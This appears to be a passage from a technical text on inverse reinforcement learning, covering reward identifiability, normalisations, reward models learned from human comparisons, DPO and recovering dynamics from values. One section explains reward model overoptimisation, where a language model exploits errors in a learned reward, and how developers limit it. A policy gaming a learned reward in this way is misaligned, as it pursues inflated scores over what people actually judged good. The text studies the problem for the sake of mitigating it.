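We can check this by substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation, with ν as the trial soft value. The terms in γE[ν(s′)] cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s). Because the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1, the exponentials of Q(s,a) sum over actions to exp ν(s), so the soft value is ν(s). Dividing each exponential by that sum gives π(a | s). Every choice of ν therefore produces a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) states the formula for tasks with a fixed last step, where ν can also change over time.

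The identifiability theorem follows by subtraction. If two rewards lead to the same soft policy, both have the form above with the same log π, so they differ by

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ. This is potential-based shaping with the sign of the potential reversed. Conversely, two rewards that differ in this way always lead to the same policy. Kang credits the theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in economics in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for reinforcement learning in 2021. More data make the estimate of π more precise but contribute nothing toward finding ν.

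Suppose the agent in the example goes from B to C 90% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is log 9 = 2.197, so the rewards must satisfy

r(B,C) + 0.9 r(C,B) − r(B,A) − 0.9 r(A,B) = 2.197

This is one equation for four unknown rewards. Three degrees of freedom remain, one for the value of ν in each state.

The simplest solution sets ν to zero everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a | s). Van der Laan and colleagues call this a pseudo-reward. It is −0.105 for moving from B to C, −2.303 for moving from B to A, and 0 for the return moves, which the agent makes with certainty. This reward only restates the agent's choice probabilities, but by the theorem no other reward explains the choices better.

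The formula also finds a reward for an agent that does not behave as the soft model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be explained this way by some reward, which may not be the agent's own. Suppose an agent has the original rewards but misreads the signs at B one time in ten. The formula would fit its behaviour perfectly but attribute its trips to A to a weak preference, with a gap of 2.197 instead of 8.1.

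### Normalisations

To report a single reward, an observer has to fix ν with an additional assumption. Economists usually assume they know the reward for one action in each state, the anchor action. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor action was replacing the engine. Many models set the anchor action's reward to zero, for example when that action is doing nothing.

Kang shows how an anchor with zero reward determines everything else. At the anchor action, the formula for the reward becomes a linear equation for the soft values:

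V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γE[V(s′)]

where the average assumes that the agent takes the anchor action. In the example, let the anchors be the move from B to A and the two return moves. The equation gives V(B) = 2.303 + 0.81 V(B), so V(B) is 12.12 and the soft values of A and C are both 10.91. The reward for moving from B to C is then −0.105 + 12.12 − 0.9 × 10.91 = 2.197.

Another convention makes the rewards in each state add up to zero. These choices give the same agent different rewards:

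| Assumption | B to A | B to C | A to B and C to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0 | −2.303 | −0.105 | 0 |
| Anchor actions earn 0 | 0 | 2.197 | 0 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | −1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises both conventions. The observer specifies a reference policy μ and the average reward g(s) that μ earns in each state. In medicine, for example, records of patients' outcomes under standard care could supply g. The method then has three steps. A classifier estimates π from the observed choices. Any method for evaluating a policy estimates the action values Q of μ under the reward log π − g. The normalised reward is

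r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s,b) + g(s)

In the paper's experiments, this method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that depends on a fixed anchor action. The advantage is easiest to understand when the agent rarely takes that action, because DeepPQR then has little data for its main regression.

Rare actions cause problems for any method that uses log π. If an agent with the original rewards visits B 10,000 times, it goes to A only about three times. If by chance it went six times instead, the estimated gap would shift by log 2, or 0.69. An observer who knew the other three rewards and tried to recover the −1 for moving to C would be off by the same amount.

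Machine learning researchers have also tried to make an algorithm learn to separate the reward from the potential. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions from a learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to make them look alike. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to recover the reward and h to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, the score at the end of successful training equals log π(a | s), which one could estimate directly from the expert's choices.

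According to Kang, recovering the reward from that score also requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, that the transition graph be sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and that training reach its exact solution. The three-state example fails the connectivity condition because every move is between B and either A or C. If the agent goes from B to C 90% of the time, the state reward for C must exceed that for A by 2.197/0.9 = 2.44, but the reward for B could be anything.

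Shehab and colleagues instead choose the simplest reward. When a task's reward may change over time, they look for the reward that changes least often, or for one built from the fewest features. Their algorithm finds the exact minimum number of changes in polynomial time. A simple reward may be easier to interpret and more likely to carry over to a new setting, but an agent's real reward can be complicated.

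### When the environment changes

Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is true as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can lead to opposite predictions.

Take the agent that goes from B to C 90% of the time, and compare the reward for ν = 0 with the reward for ν(C) = 10 and ν = 0 elsewhere:

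| Move | ν = 0 | ν(C) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| B to C | −0.105 | −9.105 |
| C to B | 0 | 10 |

Under the second table, the agent loses 9.105 going to C and gains 10 on the way back, so the round trip is worth −9.105 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.105, as in the first table. Both tables predict exactly the observed 90%.

Now suppose someone reroutes the passage toward C so that it ends in A. Both actions at B then lead to A and differ only in their immediate rewards. With ν = 0, heading toward C earns −0.105 and heading toward A earns −2.303, so the agent should still choose the passage toward C 90% of the time. With ν(C) = 10, the rewards are −9.105 and −2.303, so it should choose that passage about once in 900 visits.

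This calculation assumes that the reward comes from the action itself, as it would if the action took effort. If the loss of 9 came from arriving in C instead, it would disappear with the rerouting and the two predictions would agree again. We can't tell these cases apart from the old behaviour either, because heading toward C always ended in C.

All three normalisations in the earlier table predict 90% after the rerouting. Each gives the two return moves the same reward, so their agreement is not evidence that the prediction is right. If leaving C earns 10 and leaving A earns nothing, all three are wrong. An anchor is a substantive assumption here and has to be justified from knowledge of the task.

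Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the two tables would still have them after a million visits to B, which correctly represents what the observer knows. However, Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated the approach only in relatively simple environments.

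Watching the agent's choices after the rerouting would reveal r(B,C) − r(B,A) directly. Combining this difference with the old equation would also give the difference between the two return rewards.

Many questions can be answered without the exact reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that log π is enough to compare any two policies if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Starting from C, the policy that always chooses C at B is worth −0.50 under the first table, and the policy that always chooses A there is worth −10.91. Under the second table, they are worth 9.50 and −0.91. The difference is 10.41 under both tables because the shaping adds 10 to the value of each policy.

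The same result lets an analyst predict what happens when a shop removes an option from a menu, as long as the remaining options keep the same consequences. Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for such predictions. They warn that comparisons under different transitions or another discount factor generally depend on which compatible reward the analyst uses.

### Reward models from human comparisons

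Demonstrations also leave the reward ambiguous in states that the expert never visits. Gleave and Toyer point out that asking people to compare alternatives can avoid this ambiguity, though it takes more mental effort from them. A person sees two short pieces of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and says which is better. Most people find this easier than assigning a number.

The usual way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two alternatives, the model assumes that people prefer the first with probability

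1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

A program adjusts a neural network, the reward model, until the total rewards it predicts make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people prefer one of two moves 90% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.197. If they prefer it every time, a larger difference always fits better, so the program needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

How much the comparisons determine depends on which pairs people see. If people compare only the two round trips from B, their choices determine the difference between −0.1 and −8.2 but not the rewards within each trip, so the rewards remain as ambiguous as they are from watching the agent. If people compare single moves, their choices can determine all four rewards up to a common constant. These comparisons would also distinguish between the two explanations of the agent's behaviour at B. With ν = 0, people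 should prefer the move toward C to the move toward A 90% of the time, while with ν(C) = 10 they should almost never prefer it.

Learning a reward from comparisons of moves works only if people judge the move itself and ignore what it leads to. Booth and colleagues found that many people who wrote reward functions supplied something closer to values. If people compare moves in the same way, the reward model learns action values, and using these as rewards in the Bellman equation counts later rewards twice.

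As before, adding a constant to the reward matters only if the task can end. For language models, people compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a number that depends only on the prompt to every answer's score does not change the predicted choices. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. This does not affect training with GRPO, which subtracts the average score for each prompt.

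Pooling the choices of many people loses information. Suppose 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The model gives short answers a reward advantage of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, the same as if everyone slightly preferred them. A policy that maximises this reward gives everybody short answers.

Once the reward model is trained, its prediction r̂(s,a) replaces r in the update, as it did for learners with hidden rewards, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. A language model receives one predicted score for each finished answer, where a mathematics task would use a verifier.

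Optimising a reward learned from comparisons makes its errors worse, because a policy that searches for high scores also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose all answers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers is then overrated by 1.8 on average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2. The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) offers little protection here because it requires the error to be at most ε for every action, and comparisons test the model only on the kinds of answers that people saw.

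Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising against a learned reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

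Human judges also disagree with one another. The people who compared answers for the training data of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of people outside that group about 70% of the time. Newer reward models may do better, but no model can reliably predict individual choices when people disagree about the same pair of answers.

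Developers limit the damage in two main ways. They can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, so that the reward model has data on the kinds of answers the policy now produces. They can also penalise the policy for departing from a reference model, which keeps it closer to the answers that people have already judged.

### Imitation without a reward

If the aim is only to reproduce good behaviour, a program does not need a reward. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the expert's choices. In the example, it counts how often the agent goes from B to C and gives that move a probability of 0.9. It needs neither a Bellman equation nor access to the environment.

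In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that behavioural cloning with a given class of policies is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning whose candidate rewards are the logarithms of those policies, multiplied by a constant. With such unrestricted rewards, inferring a reward first has no advantage over cloning. It can help when the observer knows something about the reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of a few features such as speed and comfort.

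For rewards of that kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound on how much more error the imitated behaviour has than the best candidate reward would leave. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, while earlier bounds shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 therefore divides the new bound by 100 and the earlier ones by 10. The new bound holds even if the true reward is not among the candidates.

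A learner can also use features to imitate an expert without identifying the reward. If the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. Gleave and Toyer explain that a policy with the same totals as the expert must earn the same return, whatever the weights are. In driving, a learner that matches the expert's average travel time and number of hard brakings does as well as the expert for a passenger who cares only about time and for one who cares only about comfort.

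Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly proposes reward weights, finds the best policy for them, and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. They prove that it ends after a small number of rounds with a policy whose performance is close to the expert's under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

Matching a policy or its feature totals also reproduces the expert's faults. The clone in the example goes to A one time in ten because the agent did. After the rerouting, it still heads toward C 90% of the time, even if that is no longer a good choice. A planner with the right reward could avoid the mistakes and adapt to the new passage, so imitation is most useful when the expert is good and the environment is stable.

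### Direct preference optimisation

Human comparisons can also train a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimisation, in 2023. Its starting point is the usual objective for training on a learned reward: a high score r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x, minus β times a penalty for departing from the reference model π_ref. The policy that maximises this objective is

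π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Like the formula for inverse reinforcement learning, this one is a log-probability plus a term that depends only on the situation. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The program can therefore put the expression with log π into the model of human choices and adjust the policy directly to fit those choices.

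Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and 90% of people prefer the first. With β = 1, the fitted policy gives the first answer 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of the first answer are ten times as large, 21.97, and the policy gives it practically always. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of β determines whether the policy still gives the answer the minority prefers.

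Direct preference optimisation avoids training a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it. It still has an implicit reward, based on the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give an answer, and this reward reflects the disagreements and gaps in the human choices. In its basic form, the method also learns only from a fixed set of answers. A separate reward model can score new answers that the policy generates during training, which helps if the scores are accurate, but inaccurate scores harm training.

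### Recovering the dynamics from values

Behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous because it reveals only differences between action values. Someone with the complete Q* table and the transition probabilities could calculate the reward exactly by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from the action value. For the move from B to A, this gives −8.626 − 0.9 × 1.526 = −10.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers transition probabilities instead of a reward. Given an agent's action values, its policy and the reward functions it trained on, the paper's method, P-learning, searches for transition probabilities that make the Bellman equation hold. In the example, the value of moving from B to C is −0.526 and its reward is −1. If transitions are certain, the next state must have a value of (−0.526 + 1)/0.9 = 0.526. Only C has that value,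 so the move must lead to C.

If transitions can be random, the values for one reward function are not enough to determine them. A move that leads to A with probability 0.51 and otherwise stays at B can have the same average next-state value as a move with different transition probabilities. Values for other reward functions give more equations. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single typical reward function is enough in a finite deterministic environment, but a stochastic environment requires at least as many suitable reward functions as states.

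In tests on three versions of a small grid with four rooms, P-learning recovered the transitions almost perfectly from 1 reward function when moves were certain, from 4 when wind disturbed them and from 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, it extracted a model from an agent that had trained only on reaching positions. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal for reaching specified velocities. P-learning takes the reward functions as inputs, so an observer who has only a record of behaviour cannot use it to find both the dynamics and the reward.
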